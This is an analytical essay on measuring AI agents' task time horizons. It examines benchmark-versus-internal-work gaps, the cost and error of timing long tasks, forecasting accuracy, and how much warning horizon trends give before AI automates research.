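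In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that was one of the five capability tests in its September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). A program can check a model's ratings against those in the dataset, so a developer could train on similar material. Better results would then raise the same doubt as better results on code. Evaluation design is harder to train for because an expert has to read every new design.

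Reliable trends in judgement are hard to obtain because expert time is expensive, experts disagree, and their standards may shift as models improve. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks.

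OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorted the text that coding agents produced in its research organisation by type of work, from deciding what to work on to reporting results. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

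Fixing a broken experiment is messy work, but the researcher finds out quickly whether the fix worked. It may take months to find out whether they chose the right experiment to run. But the small share for planning is only weak evidence that agents plan badly, because stating a decision takes fewer words than writing a program, and researchers may prefer to make such decisions themselves.

### Internal task data from OpenAI and Google

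Naam's essay uses this kind of company data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), and Google's from the material published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For each company, Naam estimates the length of internal task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, then compares it with the 80% horizon on METR's tasks implied by the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The essay also draws comparisons with the best models available on September 1, 2026, and with *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress.

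| 80% horizon compared with internal work | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Inferred from the ECI for the leading models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google (26.7 hours divided by 133 and by 177). For judging benchmarks, the ratios of 33 and 41 are relevant because they compare models with themselves. The ratios of 133 and 177 are higher mostly because they compare each company's internal work with stronger models.

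An 80% horizon of twelve minutes does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement in September that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction and only has to complete some of the long tasks, while an 80% horizon requires success on four out of five. Agents with a short reliable horizon can also still be useful. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

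Success rates depend heavily on what counts as a task and what counts as success. METR chooses its tasks before any agent sees them, while in OpenAI's data a task is whatever a researcher asked an agent to do. According to OpenAI's September account, an AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed some of the messiest work. Researchers could also intervene, whereas METR's agents get no help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Leaving out uncertain outcomes and allowing interventions both probably make OpenAI's internal success rates look better than they would under METR's rules.

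*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives the main result of the November data, a 46% success rate on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. An internal horizon therefore depends heavily on which jobs researchers choose to delegate.

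Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it finds that some components are becoming automated, with people still involved. These findings are consistent with a short internal horizon, but they don't confirm Naam's estimate of it. Even fast and reliable agents might not speed up research much if people or computing power remain the bottleneck.

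### How much of the gap is real

Naam discusses three objections, which could explain different amounts of the gap. One is that the ECI may be the wrong way to convert a model's benchmark scores into a horizon. METR's measurements provide a rough check. Its latest horizon for leading models is about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's main figures are, the 80% horizon should be between four and ten hours, since past 80% horizons have been between a tenth and a quarter as long. The ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, well within that range. The figure of 26.7 hours for the leading models is far above it, so the objection holds for the ratios of 133 and 177 but not for 33 and 41.

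Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but that would not explain why OpenAI's own models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores would lead one to expect. Anthropic's agents may well be better at real work than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has not published comparable task data, and METR's heavily redacted assessment doesn't provide it.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checked that people could do its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to make a flawed idea work or to fix a fault in a system it can't access. Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every length, as rejected pull requests do. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would shrink 33-fold if about 18% of internal tasks were impossible, so such tasks could explain almost all of Naam's ratio at 80%.

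Impossible tasks can explain only a small part of the gap at 50%, because the same share of them would only halve the 50% horizon. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, which is 15 to 20 times shorter than a working week. These figures are rough and may not cover exactly the same models, but the gap is far larger than a factor of two. Impossible tasks may still be one reason the gap is wider at 80% than at 50%.

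A difference in how OpenAI and METR measure human time could explain much more. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the company's code, OpenAI would count the same task as much shorter than METR would. If that difference is as large as the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and maintainers, a ratio of 33 shrinks to between 2 and 7, and a modest share of impossible tasks could explain much of the rest.

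Much of the gap may therefore come from measuring human time differently, which is reassuring about METR's measurements. But an employer who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's work an agent can take over still has to discount the time horizon, even if agents perform exactly as METR's curve predicts.

### A constant discount or a widening gap

If real-work horizons stay k times shorter than benchmark horizons, they trail by a fixed delay, just as computer use may trail software. With a doubling time of T months:

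delay = T × log₂(k)

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a ratio of 33 means a delay of about 18 months, and a ratio of 41 means about 19. If the ratio stays constant, agents in mid-2028 would be able to do in real work roughly what the benchmarks showed at the end of 2026.

If real-work horizons doubled every 7.2 months, half as fast as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold gap between them would grow to 330-fold in two years. OpenAI's 80% horizon would take about four and a half years to go from 12 minutes to a 40-hour week, compared with a little over two years if the gap stayed constant.

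Naam argues that the gap between benchmark horizons and real work is widening. According to the essay, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Training on checkable tasks would be a plausible cause of a widening gap.

But four months is too short to establish a trend. METR's doubling time implies a little more than a twofold increase over that period, so the gap would only have about doubled even if the internal horizon had not grown. An 80% horizon can easily change by a factor of two for other reasons. With a slope of 0.6, for example, it would halve if the share of impossible tasks rose from zero to 7%.

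The tasks were also changing. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work as agents improved. Tasks of the same estimated length may also have become harder, because people start trying requests that used to be hopeless. Success rates in each length band would then rise slowly, or even fall, while the agents got better. The slow growth that Naam found could partly reflect researchers' growing confidence in their agents.

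Other evidence weakly suggests a roughly constant discount. Success rates rose by similar amounts on METR's messier and cleaner tasks, but those results predate most of the recent expansion of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 in several bands of task length. Models also went from clearly failing METR's evaluation-design task to borderline passing within a year. These results count against progress being confined to checkable work, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of eight.

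OpenAI and Google could find out by saving a fixed sample of past requests, with the files and context the agent had at the time, and running each new model on all of them. Changes in what researchers choose to request would then not affect the result. If contractors and employees who know the code both timed themselves on some of the requests, the companies could work out how much of the discount comes from context.

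## Measuring tasks too long to time on humans

Companies can time people on tasks that take a few hours, but hardly anyone has timed people on tasks that take days or weeks. METR had human timings for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its first suite, but for only five of the 31 in its later suite, TH1.1. The best agents now have horizons in this range, so their measured horizons depend largely on researchers' guesses about how long people would need.

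### Where direct measurement gives out

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Models soon became too capable for those tasks to measure well. In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours on TH1.1 was unreliable. That range spans about ten months of progress at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. The longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours, so the 55-hour figure comes entirely from extrapolating the fitted curve.

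Adding more short tasks wouldn't help. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. Those results can't be used to find the task length at which it starts to fail half the time. The post concludes that the shortest tasks add almost no information. They can also distort the estimate, because with METR's fitting method a few failures on them can move it by hours. A METR employee agreed in a reply that the real horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what TH1.1 could accurately measure.

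The post recommends adding tasks of 16 hours to five days and raises the question of why METR hasn't done so, since it has the money. The METR employee replied that long tasks are hard to make and that money is only part of the problem. Another commenter estimated that the existing baselines, which are incomplete, took several researcher-years of work.

### What it would cost to time a month's work

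A working month is 167 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian report that a METR task typically gets about four human attempts. Four attempts at a one-month task would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of the 2,529 hours spent on all the baselines in METR's first paper. TH1.1 has 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Four attempts at each of 31 one-month tasks would take about 20,700 hours, or ten years of one person's work, and cost about $2 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

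This is optimistic because many attempts fail. METR's baseliners succeeded in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the first paper, and in little more than a fifth of their attempts at tasks of around 12 hours. If one person in five finished a one-month task, four attempts would have a 41% chance of producing no completion time.

The next table shows how much labour it would take to reach a given precision. The precision figures assume that individual baselines for month-long work would have the same error that METR found in individual baselines. The labour figures assume that people who fail also work for the full month.

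| Successful baselines | 80% of measured lengths fall within | Person-months if everyone succeeds | If half succeed | If one in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 2.7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | a factor of 2.0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | a factor of 1.6 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

A large AI company could afford this, but it couldn't shorten the calendar time. Twenty people can attempt a task in parallel, but each still needs a month. At the current pace, horizons would grow by about a fifth in that month. A one-year task would take at least a year to time, and horizons would grow tenfold in that year. METR would have to start timing such tasks long before any model could do them and guess which would still be useful by then.

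### Errors in the lengths of long tasks

METR compared its researchers' time estimates with the times of baseliners who later completed the same tasks, and 80% of the estimates were within about a factor of four. However, METR relies on estimates mainly for tasks that nobody attempted or finished. Those tasks are probably harder to judge, so the real error may be larger. When METR revised its suite for TH1.1, it changed the human time of 26 existing tasks, in half the cases because it had changed the task itself.

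METR tested how much overestimates among the longest time labels matter by capping every label at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few extreme overestimates can't explain the long horizons. However, the test wouldn't detect errors below the cap, such as a two-hour task labeled as six hours.

METR's practice of dropping failed human attempts has the opposite effect, which grows as people fail more often. Suppose five people each get 167 hours for a task. One finishes after 150 hours and the other four are still working when time runs out. METR's rule would set the task's length at 150 hours. An analyst who assumed that everyone has the same chance of finishing in any given hour would divide the total hours worked by the number of successes, which gives an average of 818 hours. The right figure depends on why the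 four failed. If they lacked the skill to do the task, 150 hours might be a fair figure for a competent person. ErnestScribbler calculated a correction of 28 to 47%, but for a suite where most tasks are much shorter than this.

Random errors have little effect on the long-run trend. METR's January note on misreadings of its work reports that adding independent noise to the baselines hardly changed the results. It also argues that even an error related to task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But according to the note, Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

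A rough calculation supports Cunningham. Suppose METR had labeled every task above eight hours as twice its true length, adding one false doubling to the newest horizons. GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours are about 14 doublings apart, so one false doubling changes the long-run rate by only 7%. But only 3.6 doublings separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 from Opus 4.6 a year later, so removing the false one would lengthen the doubling time over that year from 3.3 months to 4.6.

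### Estimates and records of finished projects

The cheapest substitute for a baseline is an expert's estimate. It assumes the expert can foresee how the work will go, including the dead ends. Asking several experts would average out their individual errors, but not their shared optimism, if any. METR could also train AI systems to judge difficulty and check them against tasks with known human times. One commenter on the forum post lists this among several active areas of research. These systems would be trained on tasks that mostly take less than a day, so their estimates for month-long tasks would be extrapolations too.

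Relying on estimated task lengths also makes it tempting to choose long tasks that are easy to build. Epoch AI and METR created MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent reimplements existing software. Opus 4.6 reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task Epoch believes would take a human engineer weeks. The original program serves as a precise specification, and the scorer can compare the new program's behaviour with it, but few month-long projects start with a finished version of what they are meant to produce. The METR employee said MirrorCode was less representative than the tasks in the existing suite, and that models had partly saturated it during development.

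Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that agents already seemed to have horizons of more than a hundred hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. The longest horizon measured on METR's own tasks at that point was about 12 hours. If a new suite contained more of these well-specified tasks than the old one, the measured horizon would rise even if no model had improved.

Records of finished projects, such as a company's time sheets or the change history of open-source software, could provide real human times at almost no cost. But the recorded time may not be working time, since months may pass between the first and last change to a program while its author works on something else. The author also usually knows the code, whereas METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer. If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did compared with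 maintainers, a project that took its maintainer 40 hours would count as 200 to 720 hours.

The records also leave out most projects that people abandoned, much as METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts. If the finished code is public, a model may have seen it in training. A researcher could avoid this overlap with training data by using private company records created after the model was trained, but outsiders would have trouble checking the result.

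### METR's second suite and inference from other benchmarks

For TH2, Kinniment and colleagues combined baselining (timing humans on tasks) with difficulty estimation, so METR can test agents on tasks that are impractical to time repeatedly. The method assumes that estimated times, such as 100 hours for a task, belong on the same scale as measured times.

Researchers can check this assumption by estimating the lengths of tasks that people have also been timed on, but they can't check it for much longer tasks, where difficulty may no longer rise with human time in the same way. If difficulty is flat between 50 and 200 hours, a small improvement could move a model's time horizon from 50 hours to 200. The doubling times on TH1 and TH2 match closely, which is mild evidence that the new labels are not badly skewed, although a change in real growth at the same time could have hidden an error.

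The more open-ended tasks in TH2 are also hard to time because there is no obvious point at which a person has finished. RE-Bench avoids this by fixing the working time and using people's average score as the pass mark. The same design would work for a month-long task, and no one's attempt would have to count as a failure, but people would still have to work on the task for a month.

Mistakes in the labels shift forecast dates less than one might expect. If all of the long labels in TH2 were too high by a factor of two, models would reach any given horizon 3.6 months later than METR's figures suggest. If they were too high by a factor of four, the delay would be seven months. Such errors hardly matter for a forecast of the 2030s, but they matter a lot to someone deciding whether a particular model is above a limit.

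An analyst can also infer a horizon from other benchmarks without timing anybody, usually from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon. This assumes that the relationship holds for models beyond those used to establish it. A small error in the conversion rate also has a large effect over a long extrapolation. If a model scores 30 points above the last one that METR measured reliably, five points per doubling would make its horizon 64 times as long, and six points per doubling would make it 32 times as long.

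Naam criticises an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours inferred from ECI. At the usual ratios between 50% and 80% horizons, it implies a 50% horizon of roughly 110 to 270 hours, far longer than any task in TH1.1. The inference might be correct, but METR's older data can't confirm it.

Researchers could also stop using hours and publish ability scores like Nguyen and Fithian's. Such a scale can be extended for as long as someone keeps writing tasks that the best models fail. Researchers could use it to see whether progress was speeding up, but nobody could tell from a score of 3.2 what an agent can do. The commenter who described METR's difficulties thought the organisation might be able to tell in 2027 whether AI made researchers ten times faster, but not whether the AI's time horizon was over 200 hours. For most purposes, the speedup would be more useful to know.

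### Comparing an agent's success curve with people's

METR's baseliners also fail more often on longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to that of the baseliners, rather than to 50%. The agent does better than the baseliners on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

On METR's logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Let a be the log-odds on a one-minute task and β the slope, with one pair of values for the agent and another for people. The lines cross at length t*, in minutes:

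ln t* = (a_agent − a_people) / (β_agent − β_people)

When the two lines have nearly equal slopes, a tiny change in either slope moves their crossing point a long way. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gave a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. When the author assumed that people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, it fell to 35.9 minutes.

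A made-up example shows why. The agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6, which gives it a 37% chance of success on a 12-hour task. People succeed at 94% of one-minute tasks, and only their success rate on 12-hour tasks varies.

| People's success rate on 12-hour tasks | Length at which people overtake the agent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes |
| 40% | 4.4 hours |
| 35% | 35 hours |
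| 30% | about 5,200 hours (2.6 working years) |
| 25% | about 90 trillion years |
| 20% | never |

The agent is the same in every row, so the method needs an accurate human success rate on long tasks. METR's data are especially poor for those tasks because few people attempted them, and some gave up for reasons unrelated to their ability. METR collected the baselines to measure how long successful people take, and never meant the failure rate to represent the best people can do.

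The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally. It reads the figure as a sign that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's existing baselines, which doesn't mean that the model was better than properly motivated engineers. It also argues that the date of catching up is much more stable than the horizon, since the stronger human baseline moved that date only from early 2026 to late 2026. This defence is reasonable if growth around that date is as explosive as the author believes, because even a huge change in the horizon would then take little time.

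The evidence for explosive growth is weaker. The formula gives an infinite horizon at a definite date if agents' slopes drift towards people's slope. A commenter objected that the slopes show no consistent drift. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which depends only on the slope, was 5.5 for GPT-4, 6.8 for o1, 4.4 for o3 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author replied that a regression on OpenAI's models found a statistically significant trend (p ≈ 0.04), but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only after Opus 4.5 was added.

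METR found that a single shared slope predicts results best, which favours the commenter. With a fixed slope steeper than people's, the crossing point would grow much faster than the ordinary horizon. In the 35% row of the table, each doubling of the agent's 50% horizon would multiply the crossing point more than a hundredfold. But the growth would still be exponential, so the crossing point would not become infinite at any date.

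Comparing agents with people is still a good idea for tasks that both have attempted many times. Unlike METR's 50% horizon, the comparison doesn't penalise an agent for failing tasks that most people also fail. Publishing both success rates for each range of task lengths is a better way to make this comparison than extrapolating two noisy lines to the point where they cross.

### What a months-long horizon would mean

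Even with perfect timings, it isn't clear what an agent with a three-month horizon could do. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires people to collaborate. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR concludes there is no right answer, because it had no tasks involving back-and-forth with a person.

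Cotra wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down for tasks that take several weeks of full-time work. A typical one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is nearly impossible to subdivide. But larger projects are often divided among people, and METR's definition of a task excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces.

Suppose five engineers work on a project for six months, each completing pieces of about two weeks and handing them over with written instructions. The project takes about 5,000 hours of labour in total and about 1,000 hours per engineer, but no single piece takes more than about 80. An agent with an 80-hour horizon might do every piece, but someone would still have to divide the work and notice when the pieces didn't fit together. METR could assign the project any of these three lengths, and the longest is about 60 times the shortest, a difference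 of almost two years of growth in time horizons at the current doubling time.

Goals also change during a long project. A customer tries an early version and asks for something else, or the team learns that the original plan won't work. A benchmark designer can fix the goal at the start, which makes scoring easier but removes much of what makes the work difficult. Alternatively, a person can play the manager, but then the agent's success depends partly on that person, and every run takes human time.

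Tasks can also be long for different reasons. One commenter on the bigger-boat post described a supposed 16-hour task as basically two eight-hour tasks put together. The post on human-relative horizons suggested that longer tasks on METR's trend might instead resemble proving a tricky theorem, where the time is spent finding an idea. A month of routine programming and a month spent on one hard proof would get the same label, but an agent might be able to do only one of them, so the measured horizon would depend on how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

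These problems make a horizon of several months much less informative than one of several hours. Test developers could reduce them by reporting results separately for solitary work and for projects with a manager, and by describing the tasks behind each figure.

### Whether growth must outrun an exponential

Some forecasters argue that horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They reason that an AI that matched people at work of every length, including projects that take years, would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it fell behind. If horizons are finite now and such an AI arrives on a definite date, exponential growth could not produce that infinite horizon, because an exponential curve is finite on every date. METR's January note calls this a good argument.

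This argument applies to a horizon measured relative to people, but METR's horizon isn't measured that way. The contractors METR used as its human baseline succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. An AI that matched them at every task length would therefore have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, which the best agents passed in 2025. For the argument to work with METR's measure, the AI would have to match people who almost never fail permanently, however long the task. An experienced team that can ask for more time and fix its mistakes may come close to that, but METR's contractors did not.

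The argument also doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin. One commenter on the human-relative proposal expected horizons to keep growing exponentially until the last few doublings. Even with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon would reach the length of a 40-year career in less than four years. After that, it would make little practical difference whether the horizon was infinite.

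The dispute matters because it affects how fast time horizons grow before that point. Suppose the first doubling from 12 hours takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 36 months.

| Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time to reach a one-year horizon | Time to reach an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
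| 10% longer | 37 months | never |
| The same | 27 months | never |
| 10% shorter | 19 months | 36 months |
| 20% shorter | 15 months | 18 months |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model with a similar setting, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". It controls how strongly growth in horizons departs from an exponential. According to METR's January note, changing this parameter alone can move the model's date for the first Automated Coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming work, from 2028 to 2050. The note also says there is little data on what the parameter's value should be. Any single date from the model therefore depends partly on the forecasters' choice of that value.

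Better data would be hard to get. After two doublings, a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last differs from constant growth by only 11 days. Forecasters would need accurate horizons over many more doublings to tell the two apart, and the next doublings all involve tasks that take days or weeks. An unnoticed twofold error in the labels of long tasks could make a year of steady growth look like a substantial acceleration, and forecasters might then choose a parameter that moves their forecast for the Automated Coder forward by years.

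## How much warning the trend gives

Time horizons would give useful warning if they changed well before AI could do most AI research or match experts in most fields. AI can't do either yet, so nobody can check whether horizons changed well beforehand. In November 2026 METR found that AI could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But AI has probably begun to speed up research at one leading company, and horizons can be tested against that smaller step. Past forecasts of the horizon provide another test, because a trend gives little warning if nobody can extend it reliably.

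### How well people forecast the horizon

The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 implies a horizon of about 8 hours in November 2026, starting from one hour in February 2025. The actual figure was much higher. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, while press accounts put it at about a working week, or 40 hours. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the 2025 paper also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but METR had only six data points.

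In late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll about the best horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. These probabilities assumed that METR would still report a comparable figure, which the staff thought only about 60% likely because the task suite had so few long tasks.

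On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might have been faster. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

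| Forecast | Made in | Predicted horizon | If the true figure is 27 hours | If it is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | March 2025 | 8 hours in November 2026 | 3.4 times too low | 5 times too low |
| Doubling every three to five months | March 2025 | 18 to 128 hours in November 2026 | within the range | within the range |
| METR staff poll | Late 2025 | 68% chance of passing 16 hours in 2026, 29% of passing 32 | passed 16 only | passed both |
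| Cotra | January 2026 | median 24 hours at year's end, 60% chance of 15 to 40 | close to the median | at the top of the range |
| Cotra | March 2026 | over 100 hours at year's end | nearly 4 times too high | 2.5 times too high |

Some of these forecasts are hard to score because the task suite has changed. All but the last were made before TH1.1, and the November figures come from TH2. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a 19% increase would be enough to raise the November figure of 27 hours above 32. The answer to the 32-hour question could also change before the year ends, since at the current pace a horizon of 27 hours on November 20 would grow to about 35 by December 31.

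Cotra's March forecast referred to the kind of tasks in METR's existing suite. The tasks in TH2 are harder, so the best models might have horizons above 100 hours on the older kind. Cotra had doubted that METR could make enough new tasks of the older kind to measure this. The January forecast, which Cotra had called much too conservative, was still closer to the available figures than the March forecast that replaced it.

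Forecasters who gave weight to the growth since 2024 did well, while extrapolating the long-run trend gave poor forecasts. But in March 2025 it would have been hard to know which trend to trust. An analyst starting from a one-hour horizon would have predicted a one-month horizon by mid-2029 if the doubling time was seven months, or by mid-2027 if it was four.

### Whether horizons moved before research sped up

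METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence about the smaller step. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

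That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

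METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026.

The next table compares this change with two others, one of which is in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Epoch AI dates the faster growth in METR's horizons to October 2024, six months after a similar change in the ECI.

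| Change | When it began | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's horizons grow faster | October 2024 | METR suggested it in March 2025 and confirmed it in January 2026 | 5 months, then 15 |
| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast | After October 2025 | November 2026, after partial reports from August | up to 13 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss falls faster | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months |

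Horizon growth sped up about a year before progress at Anthropic did, which is consistent with horizons being a leading indicator, but the two changes may be largely unrelated. The 2024 speed-up in horizon growth coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, when agents were too weak to contribute much to research. It probably made agents useful to researchers sooner, but it wasn't an early sign of AI automating research.

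The trend has so far not passed a stricter test, because horizon growth did not change again when AI began to speed up research. The doubling time on TH2 is about the same as in 2024 and 2025, so anyone watching only the growth rate of public horizons would have missed the change at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's index. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The data from public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who follows these trends closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

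The length of the horizon may have been more informative than its growth rate. If METR is right about the causes, AI became the main source of Anthropic's speed-up while the best public horizon was rising from about 5 hours to about 27. Both figures are far below the one-month (167-hour) threshold that Kwa and colleagues chose. Someone who waited for that threshold before expecting effects on research would have waited too long.

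A simpler explanation doesn't involve AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up could then come from the same large expansion of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year after OpenAI's. If AI assistance were the cause, it would be odd for the second speed-up to look so much like the first, which happened before agents could help.

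The public data can't rule this out. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A forecaster would need this information to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Publishing it might not settle the dispute, though, since METR found much of it ambiguous.

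### Delays between an ability and a published reading

Even a leading indicator gives little warning if its measurements are published late. METR's evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. METR published o3's horizon on the day of the model's release, April 16, 2025. But Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and METR didn't add its horizon until February 3, 2026, eleven weeks later. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

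METR warned at the same time that TH1.1 was unreliable above 16 hours, but it didn't publish horizons from a replacement suite until November 20, more than six months later.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them. In assessing Anthropic, METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees got access to it, because a model can help build its successor from then on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models as of July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders learned this on November 5. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report.

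The table shows how much horizons would grow during each delay if they doubled every 110 days.

| Delay | Length | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A quick evaluation | 2 weeks | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, release to published horizon | 11 weeks | 62% |
| Anthropic's July models, to METR's published review | 16 weeks | about double |
| METR's warning about TH1.1, to its first TH2 results | 28 weeks | 3.4-fold |

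The delays come out of whatever warning the trend provides:

warning time = T × log₂(H/h) − L

Here T is the doubling time, h is the latest published horizon, H is the horizon at which the outcome happens, and L is the delay between a company having a model and outsiders learning its horizon. Suppose h is 27 hours, T is 3.6 months and L is four months. If AI can do most AI research once its horizon reaches one working month, the warning time is about five and a half months. If the horizon must reach a working year, or 2,000 hours, the warning time is about 18 months. If AI's help with research halved the doubling time, these warning times would fall to less than one month and about seven months.

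Nobody knows H, the time horizon agents would need to do most AI research. If choosing the right experiments remains the bottleneck, agents might never do most of this research, however long their horizons on software tasks. The trend is therefore a fairly good guide to when horizons will reach a given length, but a poor guide to when research will be automated.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers measure the result on text they have held back:

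loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in the held-back text, and p is the probability the model gave each correct token. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity differently, and here it would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

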